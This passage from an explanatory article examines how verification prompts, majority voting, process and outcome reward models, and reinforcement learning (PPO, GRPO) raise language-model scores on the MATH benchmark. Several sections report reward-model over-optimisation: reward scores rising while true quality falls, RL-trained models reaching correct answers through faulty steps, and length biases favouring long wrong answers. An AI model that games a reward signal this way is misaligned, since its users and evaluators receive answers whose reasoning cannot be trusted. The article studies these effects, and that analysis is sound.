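| Algebra | 74.3% | 83.6% | 86.9% | 92.9% | 95.6% |
| Number theory | 55.7% | 77.2% | 85.6% | 89.1% | 94.1% |
| Counting and probability | 56.3% | 70.6% | 77.3% | 84.6% | 89.0% |
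| Geometry | 41.9% | 53.4% | 54.0% | 61.7% | 64.9% |
| Precalculus | 29.8% | 51.5% | 53.9% | 64.1% | 67.8% |
| Intermediate algebra | 26.3% | 50.1% | 56.6% | 63.3% | 74.4% |

Code verification helped most in number theory, where it added 8.4 points. A program can often test a number theory answer by substituting it into the conditions or by trying every candidate. Prealgebra gained only 0.2 points, but its score was already above 86%.

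Geometry had much more room to improve and still gained only 0.6 points. Zhou and colleagues suggest that geometry often requires a model to work with images as well as text. That can't be the whole explanation, because plain voting raised the geometry score by 8.3 points without any images. The model must sometimes have correctly answered problems that it usually got wrong. A check may miss an error if the model misunderstands the figure and repeats the mistake in the verification program.

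### Weighting the votes

For the final score of 84.3%, Zhou and colleagues sampled 16 solutions to each problem and held a vote, as the Minerva researchers had done with 64. They gave more weight to solutions that had passed their own check. The score of a candidate answer *a* is

Score(*a*) = w_T × T(*a*) + w_U × U(*a*) + w_F × F(*a*)

where T(*a*), U(*a*) and F(*a*) are the numbers of solutions that gave answer *a* and ended their check as True, Uncertain or False. The evaluator submits the answer with the highest score. If all three weights are 1, this is ordinary majority voting. Unlike methods that use a trained reward model to choose an answer, weighted voting requires no second model.

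One example in the paper is to find the 39th digit after the decimal point in 1/19. The digits repeat every 18 places, so the 39th is the same as the third, which is 2. The model writes ten solutions, and the weights are 1 for True, 0.5 for Uncertain and 0.2 for False.

| Answer | True | Uncertain | False | Plain votes | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (correct) | 3 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 3 + 0.5 + 0 = 3.5 |
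| 5 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 6 | 1 + 0.5 + 0.8 = 2.3 |

The answer 5 would win a plain vote six to four, but 2 wins the weighted vote. Solutions with a False result still get some weight because the model sometimes gives a correct answer after a faulty check.

The checks were informative enough to use for weighting votes. On average over five samples, 95.9% of the solutions marked True were correct, compared with 73.5% of solutions overall. Some of that difference may be because answers to easier problems are also easier to verify.

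But weighting contributed very little to the final score. The last step raised the score by 10.8 points, from 73.5% to 84.3%. The 2023 version shows plain voting only as a curve in a figure, but a table in the 2024 version gives 83.5% for a plain vote over 16 checked solutions. Plain voting would therefore have supplied 10.0 of the 10.8 points, and the weights the other 0.8. The text of the 2024 version gives 83.3%, but the subject scores agree with the table.

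Zhou and colleagues also took a plain vote over 16 solutions written without the verification prompt. The vote scored 79.9%, 10.2 points more than a single solution. Voting added about ten points and the checks almost four, whether each was used alone or with the other.

### Did one model double its score?

The score rose 42.1 points, from 42.2% to 84.3%. Code Interpreter with code forbidden scored 18.6 points higher than GPT-4. Allowing code then added 8.9 points, the verification prompt 3.9, plain voting 10.0 and weighting the votes 0.8. The first step is the largest and probably involved a change of model. It is also the least controlled, because different researchers measured the two scores.

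Starting from 60.8% gives a fairer measure of elicitation, because all the later results used Code Interpreter. From there, the score rose by 23.5 points, and the error rate fell from 39.2% to 15.7%. That is a large gain for a model whose weights did not change, but it required a Python tool and 16 solutions per problem as well as new prompts.

The abstract of the 2023 version makes a different comparison, reporting an improvement from 53.9% to 84.3%. The 53.9% is the previous best published score, which Zheng and colleagues obtained from ordinary GPT-4 with progressive hints. Code Interpreter itself scored 69.7% before the new methods. The 2024 abstract omits the figures.

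Most of the rise from 69.7% to 84.3% came from majority voting, which researchers had already used on MATH in 2022. The two new methods, code-based verification and weighted voting, together added 4.4 points over a plain vote with the same number of samples. The technology news site The Decoder reported that the two methods "greatly enhance" Code Interpreter's mathematical capabilities.

GPT-4's starting score also partly reflects training on the benchmark's own training problems. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the company mixed data from the MATH and GSM8K training sets into GPT-4's training to improve its mathematical reasoning. It held back part of this data, and the rest was a tiny fraction of GPT-4's training data. Training on these problems is legitimate and isn't evidence that GPT-4 saw the test problems, but it means the 42.2% doesn't measure how well a model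 does with no preparation for MATH. OpenAI recommended treating GPT-4's GSM8K score as between few-shot prompting and full tuning on the benchmark, and the same caution seems reasonable for MATH.

### Ten simple prompts for ChatGPT

In *Assessing the Impact of Prompting Methods on ChatGPT's Mathematical Capabilities* (December 2023), Chen, Wong and colleagues reported much less success with prompts. They placed ten short texts before questions for ChatGPT-3.5. Some described the question as easy or difficult, and others told the model to be confident, to be an accurate calculator, or to give no explanation. In three cases, they first chatted with the model about mathematics, physics or nothing in particular.

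ChatGPT scored 29.2% on MATH without any of these prompts. The prompts changed that score by between −6.4 and +2.4 points. Telling the model that it was very confident at mathematics raised it the most, but lowered the score on GSM8K by 7.9 points and on the mathematical parts of MMLU, a multiple-choice test, by 17.5. A chat about mathematics raised the MMLU score by 11.8 points and lowered the GSM8K score by 28. None of the ten prompts improved all three scores.

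Even the gain of 2.4 points on MATH may be due to chance. Every MATH score in the study is a multiple of 0.2 points, which suggests that each prompt was tested on 500 problems. A score near 29% on 500 problems has a margin of error of about four points either way.

These results are consistent with the GPT-4 experiments. Chen and colleagues tested a weaker model, and most of their prompts changed only the tone or the description of the task. The verification prompt for Code Interpreter was also a short instruction, but it led the model to run more programs and use their output. Zhou and colleagues also found no improvement when they asked for a check without code.

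Telling the model to give no explanation consistently lowered its score, by 6.4 points on MATH, from 82.0% to 18.8% on GSM8K, and from 79.5% to 20.8% on MMLU. Chen and colleagues concluded that the model gets more answers wrong when it skips the intermediate steps. That fits the earlier evidence for chain-of-thought prompting, but the size of the drop is doubtful. Random guessing on MMLU's four options would score about 25%, so the 20.8% score probably reflects some replies from which the grader could not extract a valid answer.

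## Let's Verify Step by Step, 2023: a reward model that picks the answer

Zhou and colleagues weighted GPT-4's votes by the model's own checks and gained only 0.8 points over a plain vote. Earlier in 2023, OpenAI researchers had trained a separate model to judge solutions, using 800,000 labels from people who read the solutions step by step. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2024) reported that a system scored 78.2% on 500 of the MATH test problems by writing 1,860 solutions to each problem and submitting the one the judging model ranked highest. A majority vote over the same solutions scored 69.6%.

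### The generator

The model that wrote the solutions, called the generator, started as the base version of GPT-4. The team trained it further on about 1.5 billion tokens of mathematical text. They then had it solve MATH training problems from a few-shot prompt, kept the solutions that reached the right answer, and fine-tuned it on those for one pass. The fine-tuning taught the generator to put each reasoning step on its own line, so that people and reward models could judge the steps separately. The team did not intend the fine-tuning to add mathematical skill.

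After that, the team kept the generator's weights fixed. They did not train it with reinforcement learning, which they described as a natural next step outside the scope of the paper.

### 800,000 labels on solution steps

The labellers read the generator's solutions and marked each step as positive if it was correct and reasonable, negative if it was incorrect or unreasonable, and neutral if it was ambiguous, such as a technically valid but subtly misleading step. The training labels run only up to the first incorrect step. The resulting dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems, or roughly 11 per solution.

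The team mostly gave labellers solutions that ended in a wrong answer but that their current reward model rated highly. Each of these must contain at least one mistake that the reward model had missed, whereas many random solutions contain obvious errors and would have wasted much of the labellers' time. The team retrained the reward model several times while collecting labels and used each new version to choose the next solutions. In a smaller experiment, they estimated that choosing solutions this way made labelling about 2.6 times as efficient as choosing them at random.

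### Training and scoring with the two reward models

Lightman and colleagues also trained two reward models from base GPT-4. The outcome reward model (ORM) predicts whether a whole solution is correct. Training it requires no human labels, since a program can compare each final answer with the reference. The team trained it on 100 random solutions per problem, a dataset about ten times the size of PRM800K. The ORM's prediction at the last token is the solution's score.

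The automatic labels used to train the ORM, like the MATH grader, mark a solution as correct even if it reaches the right answer by bad reasoning.

The process reward model (PRM) learned from the human labels to predict, at the end of each step, whether that step is correct. Its training labels give the same information as the ORM's for a fully correct solution, but for an incorrect one they also show where the first mistake is.

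To rank whole solutions, the team had to turn the PRM's step predictions into one number. They multiplied them:

Score = p₁ × p₂ × … × p_T

where p_i is the predicted probability that step i is correct and T is the number of steps. The product estimates the probability that every step is correct. Suppose a solution has five steps with probabilities 0.98, 0.97, 0.99, 0.96 and 0.95. Its score is about 0.86. If the third step instead gets 0.30, the score drops to about 0.26. An average would drop only from 0.97 to 0.83, although one false step is usually enough to ruin a derivation.

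The product also penalizes longer solutions. A solution with five steps at 0.97 each scores 0.86, but one with twenty such steps scores only 0.54. A solution that spells out every line can therefore rank below a shorter one whose steps are no more reliable.

### Results on MATH and on newer exams

At test time, the team used best-of-N selection, and the grader marked only the final answer of the chosen solution.

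The team also tested the reward models on Advanced Placement (AP) exams, which American high-school students take for college credit, and on the AMC 10 and 12. These exams were recent enough that the generator was unlikely to have seen them in training.

| Test | Problems | Solutions per problem | Majority voting | ORM | PRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH subset | 500 | 1,860 | 69.6% | 72.4% | 78.2% |
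| AP Calculus | 45 | 100 | 80.0% | 68.9% | 86.7% |
| AP Chemistry | 60 | 100 | 71.7% | 68.9% | 80.0% |
| AP Physics | 45 | 100 | 82.2% | 77.8% | 86.7% |
| AMC 10 and 12 | 84 | 100 | 32.8% | 49.1% | 53.2% |
| All newer exams | 234 | 100 | 61.3% | 63.8% | 72.9% |

On the MATH subset, the PRM led at every N plotted, and its lead grew as N increased. Extra solutions soon stop helping a vote, but they can still help a reward model, which can pick a correct solution even if no other solution agrees with it.

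The PRM solved 29 more problems than the ORM, which solved 14 more than voting. With 500 problems, a score in this range has a margin of error of about four points either way, so the ORM's lead over voting is weak evidence that it was the better selector. The ORM also did worse than voting on all three AP exams. The PRM came first on every exam, but most of the exams are small, and its lead over the ORM on the AMC is about three or four problems. The paper's text gives a total of 224 exam questions, but the rows of its table add up to 234.

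### Separating the labels from the training data

The PRM beat the ORM, but their training sets differed in size and in how the solutions were chosen. To compare the kinds of label fairly, Lightman and colleagues ran a second experiment with small models, pretrained with about 1/200 as much compute as GPT-4. They sampled between 1 and 200 solutions per problem from a small generator and trained three series of reward models on the same solutions. Human labels would have cost too much, so they used the large PRM to label the solutions for two of the series.

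- One series learned from the large PRM's judgment of each step.
- Another learned from the large PRM's judgment of each whole solution.
- The last learned from an automatic check of the final answer.

The reward model trained on step labels had the best best-of-500 score at every dataset size. The one trained on the large PRM's whole-solution labels came second, noticeably ahead of the one trained on final-answer checks. Lightman and colleagues attribute the gap between these two to solutions that reach the right answer by bad reasoning, which the answer check labels as correct and the large PRM often doesn't. Part of an ordinary ORM's disadvantage therefore comes from wrong labels, and the rest comes from the fact that its labels don't show where the mistakes are.

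In 2022, Uesato and colleagues had instead found that step labels and outcome labels led to similar final scores on grade-school problems. Lightman and colleagues used a stronger model, far more human labels and harder problems, but did not test which of these changes mattered.

### What the 78.2% measures

The 78.2% score on MATH came from a system with a specially tuned generator, a second GPT-4-sized model trained on human labels, and 1,860 attempts at each problem. It is easily misquoted as GPT-4's own score or as the result of reinforcement learning. A user who asked GPT-4 a question once had none of these additions. Zhou and colleagues listed ordinary GPT-4 at 42.2% on the full test set.

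The reward model accounts for only part of the 36-point gap between the two figures. Voting on the same solutions had already reached 69.6%, so choosing by PRM instead added 8.6 points. The other 27 or so came from the tuned generator, the written steps, the large number of samples and differences in the test problems.

OpenAI's announcement, *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023), may have encouraged the confusion with reinforcement learning. It opens by announcing a model trained "by rewarding each correct step of reasoning". This refers to the training of the reward model, but it sounds as if a model learned to solve problems by earning rewards. According to a later passage, the researchers generated many solutions and picked the highest-ranked one.

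### Where MATH-500 comes from

The team worried about overfitting if all the labelled solutions came from the 7,500 training problems, so they moved 4,500 test problems into the training data. PRM800K therefore covers 12,000 problems. The remaining 500 test problems, chosen at random, became MATH-500.

Anyone who trains on PRM800K therefore trains on solutions to 90% of the original test set. Of the 5,000 problems in that set, only the remaining 500 could still be a fair test of such a model.

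The smaller set takes less compute to run but is less precise, since each problem is worth 0.2 points. Artificial Analysis' *MATH-500 Benchmark* lists GPT-5 (High) first with 99.4%, ahead of two models with 99.2%, a difference of one problem.

### The cost of 1,860 attempts

Testing with 1,860 solutions to each of 500 problems requires 930,000 solutions in total. If a solution averages 300 tokens, the generator produces more than half a million tokens per problem, all of which the reward model must then process. Scoring takes less compute than generating, because the PRM can process a finished solution in a single pass, but both models are the size of GPT-4. Minerva's best score used 64 solutions per problem and no reward model.

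More samples also help less if the selector makes mistakes. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) measured this effect using 32 solutions that a small model wrote for each of 512 GSM8K problems. A perfect checker picked a correct solution for 77.2% of the problems, which were all the problems that had one. Reversing 10% of the checker's verdicts at random lowered the score to 53.1%. Reversing 30% lowered it to 28.7%, and reversing half lowered it to 21.1%, no better than choosing a solution at random.

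A small error rate matters so much because wrong solutions often greatly outnumber right ones. Suppose that 2 of 32 solutions are correct and the checker is right 90% of the time. On average it passes 1.8 of the correct solutions and 3 of the 30 wrong ones, so a random pick from those that pass is correct less than 40% of the time. This imbalance is worst on the problems that need the most samples. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) also found, when human experts re-examined mathematical solutions that had passed a practical checker, that a pass was more likely to be false if it had taken more samples to get.

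### When more samples lower the score

Best-of-N picks the solution with the highest reward model score. As N grows, the samples include more wrong solutions, and a rare one can score high enough to be picked over every correct solution.

Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, worked out when this happens. Suppose the scores of correct solutions to a problem follow a bell curve with mean μ_c and standard deviation σ_c, and those of wrong solutions follow one with mean μ_w and standard deviation σ_w. With few samples, the higher mean tends to win. With many, the highest score in each group depends mostly on how widely the scores spread. If correct solutions score higher on average but wrong ones vary more, accuracy first rises with N and then falls towards zero. The highest wrong score catches up with the highest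 correct one at roughly

n* = exp[(μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²)]

For example, if the means differ by 1 and σ_w is 1, the crossover comes at about 260 samples when σ_c is 0.7 and at about 270,000 when σ_c is 0.8. A small change in the spread of the scores can therefore determine whether the decline is ever observed. The formula is approximate and leaves out how many of the solutions are correct.

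Yano and colleagues then used six public reward models, none of them a step-by-step PRM, to score 10,000 solutions to each of many problems, including some from MATH. Correct solutions had higher average scores, but the scores of wrong ones often varied more, a condition the theory requires for accuracy to decline. In some settings accuracy rose and then fell. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) reports a similar curve for choosing computer programs. When a learned reward model picked the programs, their true quality peaked at around 512 samples and then fell, while the model's scores kept rising. Selection by running the programs kept improving up to 2,048 samples.

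OpenAI's PRM showed no such decline on the MATH subset, where its lead was still growing at high N. The ORM did slightly worse on the easiest problems as N increased. The PRM may have avoided this because the team deliberately trained it on the wrong solutions that earlier versions rated highest.

A PRM can also guide a solution as it is written, by scoring unfinished solutions so that only the best are continued. Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, compared this search with independent sampling, using two 7-billion-parameter generators. They counted a problem as solved if any finished solution was correct. With one finished solution, the search did better. With 32 on MATH, it did worse by nearly 30 points, because it had discarded every path that could have led to the right answer, based on the reward models' scores. This test differs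 from best-of-N, and it favours independent sampling, whose solutions vary more. But the losses were generally larger on harder problems, where guidance would be most useful.

### Later tests of PRMs as selectors

OpenAI's result led other groups to build PRMs, but most of these have been less useful for choosing answers. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) tested a range of public PRMs on solutions from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba. With eight solutions per problem, every earlier PRM it tested did worse than a majority vote on average over seven benchmarks.

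| Selector | MATH, 8 solutions | MATH-500, 64 solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Majority voting | 87.1% | 84.2% |
| PRM, 7B, trained on PRM800K | 86.9% | 83.6% |
| Math-Shepherd PRM, 7B, automatic labels | 85.4% | 79.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 88.0% | 87.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 88.7% | 87.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-RM-72B (an ORM) | 88.5% | 82.0% |
| Any solution correct (needs the answer key) | 92.0% | 96.0% |

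The PRM trained on OpenAI's labels did no better than voting, although OpenAI's PRM had beaten voting by 8.6 points. The difference could be because OpenAI's PRM was a much larger model, scored solutions from the same generator that had produced its training data, and had 1,860 of them to choose from. The Qwen generator also left less room for improvement. *SCAN* (Ding, Shi et al., 2025) reports that it scores 83.6% on MATH with a single solution. With eight solutions, even a perfect selector could add only about eight points, and voting already captured nearly half of that.

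The only two PRMs that beat voting in both columns are the team's own. When a 72-billion-parameter generator wrote the solutions, the smaller one fell just short of voting on average, though not on MATH. The team's ORM beat voting with eight solutions on MATH but lost to it with 64 on MATH-500. Because the two columns use different problems, this is only weak evidence that more samples hurt the ORM.

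Most of the weaker PRMs learned from automatic labels, which are far cheaper than human ones. The usual method, Monte Carlo estimation, has a model complete the solution several times from a given step. In the version Zhang and colleagues recommend, the step counts as correct if any completion reaches the right answer. The label therefore measures the chance of success from that point on rather than whether the step is correct, since a strong model can recover from a mistake and a weak one can fail even when the step is sound.

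Multiplying such estimates to score a solution makes little sense, because each one already accounts for the steps that follow. Zhang and colleagues found that for PRMs trained on Monte Carlo labels, choosing answers by the last step's score alone worked better than using the product of the step scores. For PRMs trained on labels from people or from a language model acting as judge, the product or the minimum worked better.

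### Finding errors and picking answers

A PRM can be good at picking answers without being good at checking steps. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tests step-checking directly. People with doctoral-level mathematical training marked the first error, if any, in 3,400 solutions from twelve models. A PRM has to identify the same step or classify the solution as error-free. Its F1 score is the harmonic mean of its accuracy on flawed solutions and on error-free ones, so a model that labels every solution error-free scores zero.

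On the MATH part of ProcessBench, the PRM trained on PRM800K accepted 90.1% of the error-free solutions but located the first error in only 48.0% of the flawed ones, for an F1 of 62.6. The best of the other public PRMs scored 53.6, and Math-Shepherd's scored 29.5. All of them did worse on olympiad problems. OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini, simply prompted to critique each solution, scored 88.9 on MATH.

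The experts also found errors in 18.8% of the MATH solutions with correct final answers, and in 51.8% of such solutions from Omni-MATH, an olympiad-level set. The team balanced the sample and dropped solutions on which the experts couldn't agree, so these are not natural rates. But they show a problem with using best-of-N to judge a PRM: the grader checks only the final answer, so a PRM isn't penalized for missing bad reasoning that reaches a correct answer, and a stricter PRM may score lower.

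Zhang and colleagues found this effect when they trained otherwise similar PRMs on different labels. Monte Carlo labels gave the best average in best-of-8, 65.9%, followed by labels from a language model with 65.3% and human labels with 64.9%. On ProcessBench the order was reversed, with average F1 scores of 40.1, 46.5 and 56.5. They also found that four public PRMs gave their lowest step score to the final step in more than 40% of the solutions. Since that step usually contains the answer, these PRMs were behaving much like ORMs.

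Human labels may not be essential for a good PRM. The two Qwen PRMs were trained on Monte Carlo labels, keeping only solutions where a large language model agreed on where the error was, and had average F1 scores of 73.5 and 78.3. Ding and colleagues corrected the labels for how often the labelling model could solve each problem, without using a stronger model as a judge. With 197,000 examples, their PRM outperformed one trained on PRM800K at both picking answers and finding errors. Step labels of some kind still seem to matter. In *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026), a PRM trained on guessed step labels located errors very poorly, and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, with its large set of step labels, remained the strongest overall.

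A PRM that is accurate on ordinary solutions can still give unstable scores. *EST-PRM* (2026) tested five public PRMs on 4,687 solutions, altered in ways that left their correctness unchanged. The Math-Shepherd and Skywork PRMs were most sensitive to changes in position, while Qwen2.5-Math-PRM and DeepSeek-PRM were most sensitive to increases in the number of steps. Some PRMs that were more accurate on the original solutions were less robust to these changes.

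## Math-Shepherd and DeepSeekMath: reinforcement learning guided by reward models

OpenAI's researchers used their reward model only to choose among finished solutions, so every new question required many samples. Reinforcement learning uses a reward model's scores to train the model that writes the solutions, so that a single attempt succeeds more often. Two teams that included researchers from the Chinese company DeepSeek tried this on models with 7 billion parameters and raised their single-answer scores on MATH by 4.4 and 4.9 points. Majority voting then added roughly nine points to each trained model's score.

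### From scoring solutions to changing the model

In each round of training, the model being trained, called the policy, writes several solutions to a training problem, and a reward model scores them. The training program then adjusts the policy's weights to make the tokens in high-scoring solutions more probable and those in low-scoring solutions less probable. The updated policy writes the next batch. *A Survey on Large Language Models for Mathematical Reasoning* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual formal description, in which each token is an action and the reward arrives either once at the end of the text or at several points within it.

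Let π_θ(o|q) be the probability that a model with weights θ writes solution o to question q, and let R(o) be the solution's score. Training tries to raise the expected score,

J(θ) = Σ_o π_θ(o|q) × R(o)

The gradient, which is the direction in which to move the weights, is

∇J(θ) = E[R(o) × ∇log π_θ(o|q)]

where E is the average over solutions sampled from the model. The term ∇log π_θ(o|q) is the change in the weights that most increases the probability of o. The program can therefore estimate the gradient by sampling some solutions and pushing each one's probability up in proportion to its score.

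If every score is positive, this rule raises the probability of bad solutions too, only less strongly. Training programs therefore subtract a baseline from each score, usually an estimate of the model's average score on that question. The difference, called the advantage, is negative for a solution that is worse than usual. Subtracting the baseline doesn't change the gradient on average, because the probabilities of all solutions add up to 1 and so the average of ∇log π_θ(o|q) is zero. But the subtraction makes gradient estimates from a few samples much less noisy.

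Training needs to limit how much the language model changes because a reward model is reliable only on text like the solutions it learned from. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) explain in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* that the usual safeguard is a penalty on the KL divergence between the language model and a fixed reference model, normally the one that training started from. KL divergence measures how far the language model's token probabilities have moved from those of the reference model.

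### Process and outcome feedback on grade-school problems

In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind (2022) tested what happens when training rewards only the final answer. They used a 70-billion-parameter model and GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. They measured the share of wrong answers and the trace error, which is how often a solution with the right final answer contains at least one wrong step. People checked 200 such solutions from each model.

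Their form of reinforcement learning, expert iteration, is simpler than the gradient method above. The model writes 96 solutions to each problem, a rule selects good ones, and ordinary fine-tuning on the selection makes similar text more likely. One version of the rule keeps solutions with the correct final answer, and another keeps the solution that an outcome reward model (ORM) scores highest. For comparison, the team also fine-tuned the model to imitate the worked solutions in GSM8K, a form of process feedback.

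| Training | Choice among 96 solutions | Wrong final answers | Trace error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of worked solutions | Majority voting | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| RL on final answers | Majority voting | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitation of worked solutions | ORM | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| RL on final answers | ORM | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| RL on ORM scores | ORM | 13.8% | 5.5% |

(All the RL models in the table started from the base model with five solved examples in the prompt.)

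Models trained by imitation and by RL on final answers gave similar numbers of wrong answers, but the RL model's correct answers more often came with faulty reasoning. In one problem, Tyrion goes out three times a day and changes his face mask twice each time, and the question is how many masks he uses every two days. The model correctly calculated six masks a day. It then wrote that there are 2 days in a day, multiplied by 2, and got the right answer, 12.

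The trace error figures are imprecise. The 19.8% falls to 7.9% if a step counts as wrong only when both raters marked it, and rises to 31.7% if one rater is enough. The corresponding range for imitation, 4.8% to 18.0%, overlaps with that range. However, the difference persists when an ORM chooses the answers.

Training on the ORM's scores reduced trace error from 12.4% to 5.5%, although the ORM had learned only from final answers. Its predictions agreed with human labels of the steps 85% of the time, but with the final-answer labels it was trained on only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that a model can learn to recognize correct steps more easily than it can learn to work out the answer and compare it with the solution's. They warn that this may be specific to mathematics, where wrong steps seldom lead to right answers.

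The benefit of RL also depended on how the team obtained the final answer. Starting from the imitation model, RL on ORM scores cut the error rate by 9.9 points, from 41.1% to 31.2%, when the model gave one answer at temperature 0. It cut the error rate by 4.5 points with majority voting and by only 2.1 when the ORM chose the answer, so training and selection were partly correcting the same mistakes. These figures slightly favour RL, because the team ran five rounds of training and kept the one with the lowest test-set error.

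### Math-Shepherd's automatic step labels

*Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) used Monte Carlo estimation to avoid the cost of having people label each step. A language model, called the completer, finishes a solution several times from a given step, and the share of continuations that reach the correct answer is an estimate of how promising the step is.

If six of eight continuations from the second step of a solution reach the right answer, that step's label is 0.75. If the third step contains a mistake and only one of eight continuations from it reaches the right answer, its label is 0.125. The paper calls these shares soft labels. It also defines a hard label, which is 1 if any continuation reaches the right answer and 0 otherwise. Both steps in this example would get a hard label of 1.

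Math-Shepherd trained its process reward model (PRM) on hard labels, mainly because they fit the standard software for training language models. Hard labels let more mistakes through as the number of continuations grows. If a model has a 10% chance of recovering from a mistake, the faulty step passes 34% of the time with four continuations and 57% with eight. In a check of 160 GSM8K steps, hard labels from a 70-billion-parameter completer matched human judgment 86% of the time with four continuations, and less often with more. The actual training labels came from a 7-billion-parameter completer with eight continuations, so the 86% figure is weak evidence of their accuracy, especially on MATH.

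For reinforcement learning, Math-Shepherd fine-tuned Mistral-7B, an open model from Mistral AI, on MetaMATH, an enlarged version of the GSM8K and MATH training sets, and then trained it with proximal policy optimization (PPO). PPO uses a second network, the value model, to predict the reward from the unfinished text, and this prediction serves as the baseline. The PRM gave a reward at the end of every step. In a comparison run, an ORM gave one reward at the end of the solution.

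| Mistral-7B | MATH, one answer at temperature 0 |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on MetaMATH | 28.6% |
| Fine-tuned again on its own correct solutions | 29.9% |
| PPO with the ORM | 31.3% |
| PPO with the Math-Shepherd PRM | 33.0% |

These scores cover all 5,000 test problems, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole 4.4-point gain from RL. The PRM's 1.7-point lead over the ORM is less certain. The same training raised the score of LLaMA2-7B, a weaker model from Meta, only from 19.2% to 21.6%.

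The abstract then reports a further increase to 43.5% "with the verification of" Math-Shepherd, but that score comes from a different test, which covers only MATH-500 and has the model write 256 solutions to each problem. The evaluator added up the PRM's scores for the solutions that reached each final answer and submitted the answer with the highest total, so the method combines voting with a reward model.

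| Selection from 256 solutions, MATH-500 | Before RL | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| Majority voting | 35.1% | 42.3% |
| ORM alone | 36.4% | 41.3% |
| PRM alone | 37.3% | 41.1% |
| Voting weighted by PRM | 38.3% | 43.5% |

Plain voting after RL reached 42.3%, so the PRM added only 1.2 points, or six problems, to the final score. Most of the rise from 33.0% to 43.5% came from voting, aside from any effect of a difference in difficulty between the two test sets.

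Before RL, the PRM alone chose answers better than voting, but after RL it did slightly worse than voting. Math-Shepherd suggests that the reward model was no longer good enough for the stronger generator. RL may also have removed many of the mistakes that the PRM could detect, leaving a larger share that it scored highly. The differences are only 11 and 6 problems out of 500, so there is little evidence for either explanation.

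### Group relative policy optimization

PPO's value model is usually about as large as the policy, so it takes a lot of memory and computation. It is also hard to train when the only reward comes at the last token, since it has to predict that reward from every earlier point. *DeepSeekMath* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which removes the value model. GRPO samples a group of solutions to each question and uses their average score as the baseline.

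For a group of G solutions with rewards r₁ to r_G, the advantage of solution i is

A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r)

where std is the standard deviation. Every token in the solution gets the same advantage. GRPO then changes the weights to maximize

J(θ) = E[ (1/G) Σ_i (1/|o_i|) Σ_t { min(ρ_it × A_i, clip(ρ_it, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A_i) − β × D_it } ]

The objective averages each token's contribution over the |o_i| tokens in solution i, then over the solutions in the group and over the questions. The ratio ρ_it is the probability of token t under the current weights divided by its probability under the weights that sampled it, so it starts at 1. When the advantage is positive, raising the ratio increases the objective, and the clip limits this increase. With ε = 0.2, for example, raising the token's probability by more than 20% does not increase the objective further.

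The last term is the KL penalty. D_it equals x − log x − 1, where x is the reference model's probability for the token divided by the current model's. D_it is zero when the two probabilities are equal and positive otherwise. The coefficient β sets the strength of the penalty.

DeepSeekMath updated the weights only once for each batch of solutions. At that update ρ_it is still 1, so the clip has no effect and the KL penalty is the only explicit restraint on drift. The penalty adds β(x − 1) to a token's advantage in the gradient. With DeepSeekMath's setting of β = 0.04, it resists large rises in a token's probability much less than large falls. The added term is only −0.04 for a token whose probability has risen from 1% to 40%, but +1.56 for one whose probability has fallen from 40% to 1%, whenever the model samples that token.

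### Eight samples, two of them right

Suppose the model writes eight solutions, two of them are right, and the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. DeepSeekMath's reward model gave graded scores, but right-or-wrong rewards simplify the arithmetic. The mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives the standard deviation for such rewards as √(p(1 − p)), where p is the share of right answers. Here it is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.43.

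- Each right solution has an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.43 = +1.73.
- Each wrong solution has an advantage of (0 − 0.25)/0.43 = −0.58.

The two positive advantages and the six negative ones add up to zero. Training raises the probability of the tokens in the two right solutions, including any bad steps, and lowers the probability of the tokens in the six wrong solutions, including any good steps.

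If all eight solutions are right or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) describes a later variant called DAPO that leaves such groups out.

Liu and colleagues identified two biases in the GRPO formula. One comes from dividing by the length of the solution. A wrong solution with an advantage of −0.58 is penalised by 0.0058 per token if it has 100 tokens, but by only 0.00058 if it has 1,000, so the model can drift towards long wrong answers. When solutions grow longer during training, people often take it as a sign of better reasoning, but this bias is another possible cause.

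The other bias comes from dividing by the standard deviation, which gives extra weight to questions that the model almost always or almost never solves. If one solution in eight is right, its advantage is +2.65, compared with +1 for each right solution in an evenly split group. According to *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026), GRPO with large groups maximizes 2 arcsin(√p) instead of p, where p is the chance of a right answer. The slope of that curve is 1/√(p(1 − p)), which is 2 at p = 50% and about 4.6 at p = 5%.

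*What Broke & Why* (2026) overstates the effect when it describes GRPO as nearly ignoring groups split evenly between right and wrong solutions. The absolute values of the advantages add up to 8 in an evenly split group of eight, and to 5.3 in a group of eight with one right solution. Without the division by the group's standard deviation, the totals would be 4 and 1.75, so the division narrows the relative gap but doesn't reverse it. Liu and colleagues' version, Dr. GRPO, drops both this division and the division by response length.

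### DeepSeekMath's scores

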